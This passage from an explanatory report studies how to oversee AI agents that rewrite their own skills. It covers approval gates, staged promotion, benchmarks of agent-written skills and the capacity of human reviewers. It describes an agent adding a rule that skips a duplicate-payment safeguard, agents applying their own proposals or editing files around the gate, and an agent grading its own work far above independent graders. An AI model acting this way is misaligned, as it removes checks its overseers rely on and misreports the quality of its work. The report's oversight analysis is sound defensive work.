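
Provenance records and reruns help the shop explain an edit that has already affected customers. If the agent had needed permission to add the timeout line, the shop could have judged the line before the agent followed it. An *approval gate* holds a proposed edit until a person or a check accepts it. While the edit waits, the agent works from the old text, so the system must store the proposal where the agent won't load it. The text that takes effect must also be the text the reviewer accepted.

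### Approving a change and approving an action

Many systems ask people to approve individual actions rather than self-edits. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, an agent that wants to run a script from a skill pauses and sends the application a request showing the call and its arguments. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Agent Skills* (2026), the Python version by default also requires approval before an agent loads a skill or reads one of its files, though developers can approve these read-only steps automatically. If a person declines, the agent is told and can suggest something else. The post's sample code prints each request and then approves it, so developers who copy it need to add the step that asks a person.

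If the shop required approval for every refund, an employee would get about 200 requests a day, and approving a refund would not mean approving the rule behind it. Requiring approval for the change takes one decision, about the line itself. But only approval of the refund could have stopped the first unchecked refund on Tuesday, because the agent issued that refund before it wrote the line.

A content scanner can also stop an edit, but it only searches the text for known dangerous patterns, such as a password. The timeout line contains no such pattern. Hermes has an optional scanner for skills that agents write, and Nous Research notes that it is "not an approval gate". OpenClaw has a scanner and also gives the agent style advice after a write has gone through, for example when the new text contains dates or update notes. If the agent had written "added during the outage of October 6" beside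 the timeout line, it might have received such advice, even though a reviewer would want that detail most.

OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a system that notifies owners after an edit is already active. When a background review changes a skill, a row labeled "Learned" appears beside the conversation in the owner's control panel, with an Undo button. Owners can have the notice posted to the conversation that prompted the review instead, but this option is off by default and does not work in Slack. With a refund agent, it would show the shop's new rule to the customer who had just received a refund.

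### How an OpenClaw proposal became a skill

Skill Workshop is the part of OpenClaw that manages skills the agent writes for itself. For several months in 2026 it had a detailed proposal process, and OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* documents the version in use in October. The process covered lessons the agent captured on its own, but when owners asked the agent to change one of their skills, it edited the file directly.

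Suppose the shop's refund skill is one that the agent created through the Workshop. The timeout line would then take this route:

1. The agent drafts the line, and the Workshop saves the complete revised skill as PROPOSAL.md. The agent loads only files named SKILL.md, so the draft has no effect on the next customer.
2. The Workshop records the hash of the live skill, 4c1e0a7, with the proposal.
3. A reviewer reads the draft and can ask for a revision, which the Workshop saves as a complete new copy. A decision counts only for the exact revision that the reviewer saw, so the agent cannot change the text between the reading and the approval.
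4. When the reviewer applies the proposal, the Workshop checks that the live skill still has the recorded hash and runs its security scanner on the draft again.
5. The Workshop saves the data needed for a rollback, and only then writes the new SKILL.md.

A proposal is always in one of five states, and people or the agent can act on it only while it is pending:

| State | How a proposal gets there | What the agent loads |
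|---|---|---|
| Pending | Someone creates or revises it | The old skill |
| Applied | Someone accepts it | The new skill |
| Rejected | Someone declines it | The old skill |
| Quarantined | Someone sets it aside, for example for a security review | The old skill |
| Stale | The live skill changes before anyone decides | The changed live skill |

The stale state protects edits that people make in the meantime. Suppose an employee corrects step 3 of the refund skill on Wednesday morning, so that the agent pays only after the duplicate check returns a result. The correction changes the live skill's hash, which makes the proposal stale. A proposal contains the whole skill, so without this rule, applying it would restore the rest of Tuesday's file and erase the correction. Git would try to merge the two edits, but the Workshop does not apply the draft, and someone has to rewrite it against the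 current text. This takes longer than merging, but the reviewer approved "continue" alongside the old step 3 and has never considered it alongside the new one.

The hash covers only the skill. If an engineer shortened the wait for the duplicate check while the proposal was pending, the proposal would stay valid, even though its line would then apply to more requests.

The checks at step 4 are also narrow. Critical findings from the scanner block a proposal, but warnings do not. Owners can add evaluators, which are programs that test or grade a draft, but OpenClaw lets a proposal through unless an evaluator finishes with the verdict "block", so a proposal can still go live if an evaluator crashes.

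Reviewers could also miss some changes because the screen for comparing applied versions of a skill left out supporting files and the block of labelled fields at the top, which includes the description. An edit to the description that broadened the refund skill to all "payment problems" would not have appeared there.

Requiring a proposal prevents unapproved self-edits only if the agent can't apply its own proposals without approval. According to OpenClaw's documentation from about the end of May, a person by default had to approve the agent's attempts to apply, reject or quarantine a proposal. An owner could remove this requirement by setting the approval policy to "auto". By October, "auto" was the default, so an agent could draft a change and apply it without approval. Owners who wanted to decide themselves had to set the policy back to "pending".

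### The approval switch in Hermes

Hermes has a simpler gate called `write_approval`, which is off by default. Nous Research suggests it for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for owners who want to watch the agent's self-improvement. When the gate is on, every change the agent makes through its skill tool, including deletions and changes to supporting files, goes into a folder of pending writes. This applies to edits made during a conversation and to those from a background review.

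The owner can list the pending writes with a one-line summary of each, open the full diff of any write, and approve or reject it. Chat applications show only part of a long diff, so the owner has to use the command line or the dashboard to read all of a large edit. The owner can also approve all pending writes with a single command, without opening any diff.

Hermes has a separate approval setting for memory. If the shop turned on approval only for skills, the agent could still save a memory note such as "The payment check is unreliable, so don't make customers wait." Hermes loads memory into every session, so the note could influence more conversations than the line in the refund skill.

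The skill gate checks changes made through the skill tool, so an agent that can also run shell commands may be able to change the same files without passing through the gate. In any system, the agent must not be able to edit the gate's own settings.

### How OpenClaw's default moved

OpenClaw's maintainers changed their approach several times in 2026. Their version numbers begin with the year and month:

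| Date | Version | What happens to a lesson that the agent captures on its own |
|---|---|---|
| End of May | 2026.5.31-beta.1 | The new Skill Workshop holds it as a pending proposal |
| June | 2026.6.1 line | The same, with screens for review |
| August | 2026.8.1 | New installations can apply it automatically, while upgraded ones keep their owner's setting |
| October | 2026.10.4 | By default, the agent edits the skill directly and saves no rollback snapshot |
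| October 15 | 2026.10.10-beta.1 | The agent applies it at once, but the system saves the previous version and offers an undo |
| Late November | Official documentation | The same default, with an optional "propose" mode that saves drafts |

Among copies of the release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.5.31-beta.1* lists pending proposals and rollback data as new features, and *2026.6.1 beta.1* adds the review screens. OpenClaw announced the feature in June under the heading "Proposal First". The official notes for the August version, *v2026.8.1*, record the switch to automatic learning and the removal of "redundant" approval prompts by default. Automatic learning could rewrite only skills that the Workshop had created. For skills that people had written, it could only suggest improvements.

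The details of the two October versions come from ClawDocs, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, which cites the beta's release notes and two code changes. Under 2026.10.4, an owner who wanted to review every lesson needed one setting to make background reviews write proposals and another to stop the agent from applying them itself. The October 15 beta removed both settings. Its upgrade tool changed "propose" to "off", so background learning stopped for owners who had asked for review. The tool archived their waiting drafts without installing them.

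OpenClaw's documentation from late November confirms that earlier releases staged proposals and that upgrading exports pending ones as drafts. By then, "propose" was again one of three modes. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a collection of copied notes, lists no new configuration options for version 2026.11.3, released on November 10, so the mode returned in another release.

The maintainers justified the gate by the lasting effect of a bad skill. The only reason given in the August notes for the new default is that the prompts were redundant, and ClawDocs reports the October change without giving a reason. The maintainers may have found that owners left proposals unread. Version 2026.10.4 had a default limit of 50 waiting proposals per agent, which suggests that the maintainers at least expected backlogs.

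November's propose mode is weaker than June's process in some respects. A draft still contains the complete proposed skill, now with the agent's reason, and opens as a diff against the live skill. But the documentation describes no stale state. If an employee had corrected step 3 after the agent wrote its draft, the diff would show the correction as a deletion, and the reviewer would have to notice it. OpenClaw doesn't announce drafts, so the owner has to remember to look for them. Once 50 are waiting, background reviews save nothing new.

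The mode also covers only background reviews. OpenClaw separately describes how an agent repairs a skill that misled it during a conversation, and does not list these repairs among the changes that wait as drafts. The refund agent added its line at the end of a conversation, so this mode might not have held the edit, but the Hermes switch would have.

When a person applies a draft the agent wrote, OpenClaw's change feed records it as a user's change, so a later investigator could conclude that an employee wrote it. An owner can also have the agent read all the waiting drafts and recommend which to keep, but the agent is then judging its own drafts.

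### The arguments for approval first and for undo

The argument for approval first has four premises:

1. A bad edit does harm every time the agent uses the skill.
2. Some of that harm appears late, or nobody can reverse it.
3. A reviewer who reads the draft recognizes a useful share of the bad edits.
4. The delay and the reviewer's time cost less than the harm they prevent.

The first premise holds for any skill the agent uses often, but the others vary from case to case. A draft is of little use to reviewers who can tell that an edit is wrong only by running it. People can also read only a limited number of drafts carefully, which is a separate problem.

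The argument for applying edits at once and undoing the bad ones rests on different claims:

1. Most edits are useful or harmless, so holding all of them back wastes good lessons.
2. When an edit is bad, its harm appears soon and somebody connects it to the edit.
3. Restoring the previous version ends the harm, and little lasting damage has occurred by then.

Wang and colleagues found that revising a rule without changing its meaning barely affected whether models followed it. OpenClaw limits each background review to at most one change and instructs it not to save transient failures, one-off tasks or guesses, so most reviews change nothing. However, an agent in the middle of an outage may not know that the failure is transient.

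Approving edits before they take effect and undoing them afterward both depend on someone reviewing the edits. If drafts awaiting approval go unread, they have no effect, so the agent keeps its old habits and loses some good lessons. With undo, every bad edit stays in force if nobody reads the notices. An owner who approves everything without reading is no better protected than one who relies on undo and ignores the notices, and the agent's lessons take effect later.

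A rough calculation shows how the considerations combine. Approval first comes out ahead when

b(1 − m) × h × d > (1 − b) × v × w + c

Here b is the probability that an edit is bad, and m is the share of bad edits that the reviewer misses. A bad edit does h of harm per day for d days, until somebody notices and removes it. A good edit is worth v per day and waits w days for review, and c is the cost of the review itself. The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the total cost of review, including the delay to good edits. The formula assumes that none of the damage done before a bad edit is removed is recovered.

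### The refund line under approval and under undo

At one double payment every five days and an average refund of $40, the timeout line costs the shop $8 a day. Suppose that one edit in twenty is bad and does this much harm, the reviewer misses half of the bad ones, a draft waits two days, and a review costs $1 of an employee's time. If nobody notices the double payments until the end of the quarter, 90 days later:

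- Harm prevented per edit: 0.05 × 0.5 × $8 × 90 = $18
- Cost of review per edit: 0.95 × v × 2 + $1 = 1.9v + $1

Approval is then worthwhile as long as a good edit is worth less than about $9 a day. If somebody noticed the problem within five days, approval would prevent only $1 of harm, which just covers the reviewer's time, so it would not be worth it even if waiting cost nothing. The time until somebody notices is probably the hardest of these numbers for a shop to estimate in advance.

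The error in this line is likely to go unnoticed for a long time, because a customer who is refunded twice has little reason to complain. The Learned notice, if one appears, would summarize the edit in a few words, and an employee who read "continue after a timeout" might see no reason to press Undo. The shop would make about 18 double payments in the quarter. OpenClaw keeps the ten newest saved versions of each skill, so if the agent had changed its refund skill more than ten times since Tuesday, the version from before the line was added would be gone, though an employee could still delete the line by hand.

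A long outage would expose the problem sooner. If the duplicate check failed for a whole day, the agent would skip it for all 200 requests and pay about ten customers twice, and an accountant might spot the double payments that week.

If the edit needed approval first, the agent would keep passing timeouts to a colleague on Tuesday afternoon, and customers would wait longer. By the time an employee opened the draft on Wednesday, the provider would have recovered, so rejecting the line would do almost no harm. The employee would see one added line and the agent's stated reason about waiting customers. If they knew about the outage, or read steps 2 and 3 of the skill, they would probably reject the line. If they read only the line and the reason, they might approve it, and the shop would get the same faulty rule a day later.

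For the refund skill, it is better to require approval before an edit takes effect, provided that the reviewer sees the whole file and the date of the episode. In May, when the Workshop was still an experimental plugin, OpenClaw recommended automatic changes only for trusted personal setups, not for shared ones or those that receive a lot of hostile input. The refund agent reads messages from strangers all day, and some of those strangers would profit from a weaker check.

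The shop doesn't need the same rule for everything the agent learns. If the agent rewords its greeting or learns a faster way to look up an order, the harm from a mistake is small and visible, so being able to undo the change is enough. OpenClaw's learning mode is a single setting for all learned skills, so the shop can't use it to treat some skills differently from others. The shop could instead make the refund skill read-only to the agent and leave the other skills open. The agent would then have to send any change to the refund skill to an employee, even one that looked harmless.

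## Testing agent-written skills and promoting them to shared use

If the employee approves the timeout line after all and the company copies the refund skill to ten shops of the same size, one double payment every five days becomes two every day. Most of the agents now following the line never encountered the afternoon outage that led one agent to write it, and some may use a payment provider whose check times out far more often. Sharing skills also spreads useful lessons, which each agent would otherwise have to learn separately.

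*Staged promotion* lets a company share skills while asking for more evidence as more agents come to depend on them. A skill moves by steps from one agent to wider use, and it has to meet a condition at each step:

| Who uses the skill | Condition | What the condition can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote it | A scan of the text and scripts | Leaked passwords, hidden commands, known attack patterns |
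| All the agents of one person, such as the refund desk's supervisor | Tests on the old and new versions | Known kinds of mistake, and abilities the agent has lost |
| All the agents of a team | A trial on a small share of real tasks | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| The whole organization | Sign-off by the owner of the procedure | Conflicts with policy, and safeguards whose purpose the skill never mentions |

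A security scan takes seconds, so it makes sense to run one before any agent loads a new skill. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports on a security study in which 26.1% of 31,132 community skills had at least one exploitable weakness.

In the trial, which software teams call a canary release, agents handle perhaps 5% of real requests with the new version and the rest with the old one, and the team compares the results. If the timeout line applied to only 5% of requests, a shop would pay somebody twice about once every 100 days while the team finds out what the line does.

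The owner is the person responsible for the procedure, such as the head of payments for refunds. The owner should sign off on one exact version, identified by its hash, after the earlier checks have removed the obvious failures.

Each step also puts the skill in a new setting. The wholesale team's agents may have different tools and skills and use a different model, so the shop should repeat the tests at each step.

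### Whether agent-written skills help

Promoting agent-written skills to shared use is worthwhile only if they improve agents' work. The most widely cited test is the benchmark *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its first version gave agents 84 tasks from 11 fields, such as finding flood risks in river data, and a program checked each result. Seven combinations of model and agent software attempted the tasks without skills, with skills prepared by people (curated skills), and with skills the agent wrote itself. According to Jiang and colleagues, curated skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. *SkillsBench Review* reports that the average with self-written skills was 1.3 percentage points lower than without skills.

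O'Reilly also reports an objection from an engineer's HackerNoon post, *You're probably using Agent Skills wrong*. In the first version, the agent wrote down what it knew about a task just before attempting it, which the post compares to the reasoning a model does anyway. A useful skill contains something a fresh model lacks, such as a note on a gap the agent discovered while struggling with a problem. The objection matters for the refund agent, which writes its lessons after an episode.

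O'Reilly adds that the engineer repeated the benchmark with skills from real debugging sessions and got much stronger results. The post contains little evidence for this. Its author edited the benchmark "to do Skills my way" and says the agents "nailed the test", but gives no score or number of tasks and admits that a full validation would have cost too much. The author also doesn't explain how the new skills were written. If an agent wrote them after working on the same tasks, they may have contained parts of the answers.

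The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent. Curated skills raise the average from 33.9% to 50.5%. For self-written skills, Li and colleagues now use two separate sessions. One reads the task and writes skills with a skill-writing guide from Anthropic, under orders not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills. They tested this on three combinations:

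| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. This result is still open to the objection that the agents wrote the skills in a session where they never tried the task, so they had no mistakes to learn from.

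Li and colleagues also read a small number of runs with unusually large gaps. In 10 of 12 such runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened the skills, so their content probably doesn't explain much of the deficit for those two agents. On one task, Claude Code spent its whole run writing the skill and never delivered the answer.

When agents did use the skills, some repeated an error that the skill presented with confidence. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them, and both runs that relied on it reported a mass about a thousand times off. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens this example. In the clearest success, the skill was in effect an answer key. It listed every page element that the checker would examine, because its writer had worked in the same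 sandbox as the test.

The human-prepared skills may also have had an advantage. Every skill file that *SkillsBench Review* examined came from the person who wrote the matching task, although Li and colleagues describe the skills as independent of the benchmark and screened for leaked answers. One skill compared hedge fund holdings for the same two quarters its task asked about. The review concludes that the average gain may be an upper bound.

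*SkillLearnBench* compared several methods for learning skills from experience, including learning from the agent's own feedback or a teacher's, on 20 tasks. All of them beat the baseline without skills, but the gains were inconsistent. Experience can also make an agent worse, as happened in the next experiment.

### Systems that decide what enters the library

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to establish why a run went well before learning from it. The system divides the record of a finished run into subtasks, each with one objective and at most one skill. It judges whether each subtask's result came from the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Only successful subtasks with a reusable discovery can change the skill library. The system merges discoveries that support the same lesson, then edits a skill, creates a new one or does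 nothing. Before each new task, a separate agent searches the library and passes on only the relevant skills.

The researchers started with an empty library and let it grow while the agent worked through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared SkillsVote with two methods that store lessons without this attribution step. One, skill-creator, turns finished runs directly into skills, and the other, ReasoningBank, saves broader memories. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five attempts:

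| Model | No skills | SkillsVote | skill-creator | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 78.8% | 77.7% |

In the skill-creator column, skills from real runs helped one model and hurt the other two, so experience alone is not enough. SkillsVote improved on the baseline for all three models, but its gain for GPT-5.5 was about four more successes in 445 attempts, which could easily be chance. Its gains on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, were also small, at 1.2 to 2.7 points. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 40.7% to 34.0% with SkillsVote. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the attribution step, because SkillsVote also searches its library differently.

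The system made larger gains with a library it had built beforehand from runs on a related benchmark and then frozen. The library added 7.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only 1.4 for GPT-5.5.

SkillsVote judges what happened in a run, whereas *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches claims to each skill that later runs can prove wrong. These claims form a contract that specifies when the skill applies and what should be observable if the agent follows it, such as required steps, forbidden actions and a stopping condition. After each run, the system checks the contract against the result. The contract may be too loose if the agent met it but failed the task, or too strict if the agent broke it and succeeded. Either disagreement can lead a model to propose a revision.

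Skill-V tests each revision on stored runs. It treats the contract as a prediction of success or failure and accepts the new version only if three measures are no worse than before:

- the share of runs in which the contract and the outcome disagree;
- the share of successful runs that the contract wrongly fails;
- the contract's average accuracy on successes and failures, counted equally.

A revision must also preserve the skill's protected meaning. If it changes a requirement the agent may never violate, at least one of the measures must improve.

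Ma and colleagues used Skill-V to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while its skill library evolved. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model succeeded in 95.3% of tasks, compared with 77.6% after similar training without a library and 89.9% for SkillRL, which mainly adds skills. Skill1 reached 97.5%, but its library held 5,000 skills, compared with about 200 for Skill-V. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Skill-V scored 85.9% and Skill1 scored 82.9%.

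Skill-V tests revisions to skills on stored runs before accepting them. Removing this test lowered success on ALFWorld from 95.3% to 75.0%. The system accepted 46 revisions without the test, 9 of which made at least one measure worse, and 10 with it, none of which did. Adding new skills without ever revising old ones gave 68.8% success, below the 73.4% of a library that never changed. Even so, Skill-V tests only revisions and puts new skills into use immediately. The test replays old records rather than running the agent again, so it can't show what the agent would do with the new wording.

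*Memento-Skills* (2026) tests rewritten skills by running the agent again. When a task fails, a model picks the skill most responsible and rewrites it. The system then generates a test case, has the agent attempt it with the new version, and uses a judge model to score the result. If the test fails, the system automatically restores the old version. It thoroughly redesigns or replaces skills whose success rate stays low. The system's accuracy was 13.7 points higher than a static baseline's on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These gains come from the whole system, including a trained component that selects skills, so they don't show how much the automatic test contributed. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) has a similar step and runs a skill's own unit tests, if it has any, before adding it to the library.

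SkillWiki, which Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWiki*, built on the model of Wikipedia and GitHub, comes closest to staged promotion. Every change begins as a candidate, then passes through four stages:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the skill.
2. It produces a structured diff, which lists changes to the skill's inputs and outputs, code, dependencies and tests, and flags those likely to break something.
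3. A reviewer examines the change.
4. The system releases the new version.

A skill has one of eight states, including draft, verified, released, degraded and archived. Agents review skills by default, but a person can override the agents at any point.

The evaluation is thin. SkillWiki turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other materials into candidate skills, and all 99 became managed skills, so the experiment does not show that SkillWiki's checks can reject a bad one. A second demonstration followed one skill through all eight states. The researchers did not measure whether agents work better with the resulting library.

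### Tests that a bad skill can pass

The easiest test to write for a new skill replays the episode that produced it. For the timeout line, the test would include a customer who is owed a refund and a check that times out three times, and the expected result would be a refund. The harmful version with the new line passes, and the old skill fails because it would have sent the customer to a colleague. Any test that an agent copied from that afternoon's other conversations would also pass the harmful version and fail the old one.

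SkillsVote would be open to the same mistake, because the refund succeeded, the agent found a reusable way around an obstacle, and nothing in the conversation counted against it. Skill-V could go wrong differently if the refund skill's contract required a completed duplicate check before any payment. Tuesday's refunds would have broken that rule and still ended well, so the system would treat the rule as too strict. A looser rule would fit the stored runs better, unless they included a double payment marked as a failure. Only a protected constraint that made the duplicate check part of the skill's meaning would reliably block the change. Memento-Skills would probably have left the skill alone, because it edits skills only after failures. But if its judge had counted passing a customer to a colleague as a failure, it might have written the same line.

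When one model writes a skill, invents its test and grades the answer, a misunderstanding can enter at all three points. In *Evaluating agent skills*, by the Ethereum developer group BuidlGuidl, an agent attempted four programming tasks without any skills. Independent graders gave its work 0, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the agent gave itself 10 every time. The agent had also seen the grading criteria beforehand and treated them as a checklist, so the effect of self-grading can't be separated from the effect of seeing the criteria. Four tasks is a small sample, but the difference in scores was large enough to hide any benefit from a skill. The refund skill is simple to check independently, because a program can read the payment log and count refunds.

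A skill can also pass every test on its own and still harm the library. In the current SkillsBench, agents did worse on 13 of 87 tasks when given curated skills. Some of those skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach the model would have chosen by default. The number of skills also matters, since tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points and tasks with four or more gained 10.

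These experiments mostly gave the agent skills already chosen for the task. In real use, an agent has to choose from everything installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to measure the difference by testing the same tasks with no skill, a hand-picked skill and an installed library. Existing results suggest the difference can be large. In the SkillsVote study, a library of 10,000 curated public skills lowered GPT-5.5's score on the hardest Terminal-Bench tasks by 10 points, even with a search step to select from it. Skill-V normally checks whether the skills it retrieves apply to the task, and it classified 29.6% of them as clearly inapplicable. When it instead chose skills only by how closely their text resembled the task, its success rate on ALFWorld fell to 71.9%.

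Before a team adopts a skill, it should run the tests with the team's whole library installed. The tests should include requests that ought not to load the skill. For the refund skill, these might be about a declined card, delivery times or a disputed charge.

### The refund line at each step

The timeout line would pass the scan, and probably the shop's usual regression tests too, because most refund requests never meet a timeout. The test that would catch it combines a timeout with a customer who has already received the money:

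```
test: second request during a timeout
setup:
  order 5512: refund already paid yesterday
  duplicate_payment_check: always times out
customer: "I returned the jacket. Where is my refund?"
pass if:
  the agent never calls issue_refund
  the agent passes the case to a colleague
```

In nearly every run, the old skill should pass this test and the new one should fail it. A tester who doesn't know about the outage can still write the test by asking what the check in step 2 is for and what happens if it returns no result. The same two questions work for any edit that lets an agent continue past a safeguard.

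Suppose nobody writes the test, and the line reaches a trial on 5% of one shop's requests. At 10 requests a day, a two-week trial covers 140. At one double payment per 1,000 requests, the chance that the trial includes at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

A team that waited for a double payment would miss the problem 87% of the time. If it also counted refunds that the agent issued without a completed check, it would be looking for an event that happens once in fifty requests:

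1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.94

The trial would then catch the line about 94% of the time, in most cases before anyone had lost money. A team should therefore decide before a trial which unusual actions, as well as which bad outcomes, it will count.

Even if every earlier check had passed, the head of payments might notice at the last step that the line removes a safeguard. The agent's lesson had some merit, because customers did wait too long that afternoon. A version suitable for all ten shops would deal with the waiting and keep the check: "If the duplicate-payment check times out, tell the customer that the refund may take a day, and pass the case to a colleague."

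## How much human reviewers can check

Few skills reach the head of payments, but approving every self-edit before it takes effect requires far more reading. *Review capacity* is the number of edits the available reviewers can examine carefully in the time they have.

Suppose a company runs ten agents, each agent proposes five edits a day, and a careful review takes six minutes. The reviews then take

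10 × 5 × 6 = 300 minutes,

or five hours a day. A reviewer with only one hour can read ten edits properly or give each of the fifty 72 seconds.

Suppose also that 2% of edits are bad, which is one a day on average, and that a careful reader catches 70% of the bad ones they read. A reviewer who picks ten edits at random reads a fifth of the total and catches 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the bad ones. Over 250 working days, the reviewer catches 35 bad edits and misses 215. Skimming all fifty is better only if the reviewer can catch more than 14% of the bad edits at 72 seconds each.

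### Rubber-stamping and justified trust

*Rubber-stamping* means approving changes without examining them enough to catch a bad one. It can look the same as justified trust, where a reviewer approves quickly because earlier checks showed that edits of this kind are nearly always fine. An employee who has tested 200 changes to an agent's greeting and found none harmful can reasonably skim the next one, but skimming a change to the agent's refund skill because the greeting changes were fine would be rubber-stamping.

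The approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching bad edits. In 20 working days the ten agents propose 1,000 edits, of which about 20 are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 approves 98% of the edits, and so does one who rejects 20 good edits because of their wording and lets every bad one through. Approving everything on a given day is also weak evidence of careless review, because a day's 50 edits include no bad ones about 36% of the time.

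People also approve quickly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the edits. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The *catch rate*, the share of bad edits that a reviewer stops, is a better measure than approvals, but calculating it requires knowing which edits were bad.

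### What happened to code review

Software teams have already seen AI tools produce more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. These averages cover the 564 developers with at least three active months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

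| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code and found nothing wrong. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

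*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. That suggests reviewers are paying less attention, although longer changes could also lower the figure.

Many reviewers say they have become less thorough since AI tools arrived. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools, 47% said they now more often fall short of the review they wanted to do, and 19% said they do so less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". These are self-reports, so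 they don't show how many defects got through.

### What people catch in permission prompts

People also review agents' actions, and researchers have measured catch rates for these reviews. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of proposed plans. The 97% approval rate might be reasonable, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

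Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own projects.

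*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. Their prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers. They may also have wanted some of the extra actions, since 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

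### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting what a machine suggests and discounting evidence against it. Researchers have found it in aviation and medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An agent that has made ten sensible edits to a skill may gain similar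 credibility before its first bad one.

The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do a task from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of the bias. The shop should therefore send refund edits to someone who handles refunds, not to whoever administers the agent.

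The effort of rejecting a suggestion also affects how well people review it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task that involved checking emissions figures an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. An approval screen that accepts an edit with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection could likewise lead reviewers to accept more bad edits.

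### Why self-edits are hard to review

These results all concern code, actions or a machine's advice, and none of the studies measures how often people catch a bad edit an agent makes to its own skills or memory. *memorywire* (2026) describes a system that shows a person the diff of each proposed memory and saves it only if they approve. In *EvoAgent* (2026), agents can propose changes to skills but not write them. Neither design shows how many bad edits reviewers would catch. Even for AI-written code, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of reviewers' bias and fatigue.

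Self-edits are probably harder to judge than code because a bad instruction can still be well written, while a broken program often fails to run. The timeout line, for example, reads like advice from an experienced colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but says the studies it identified did not test this.

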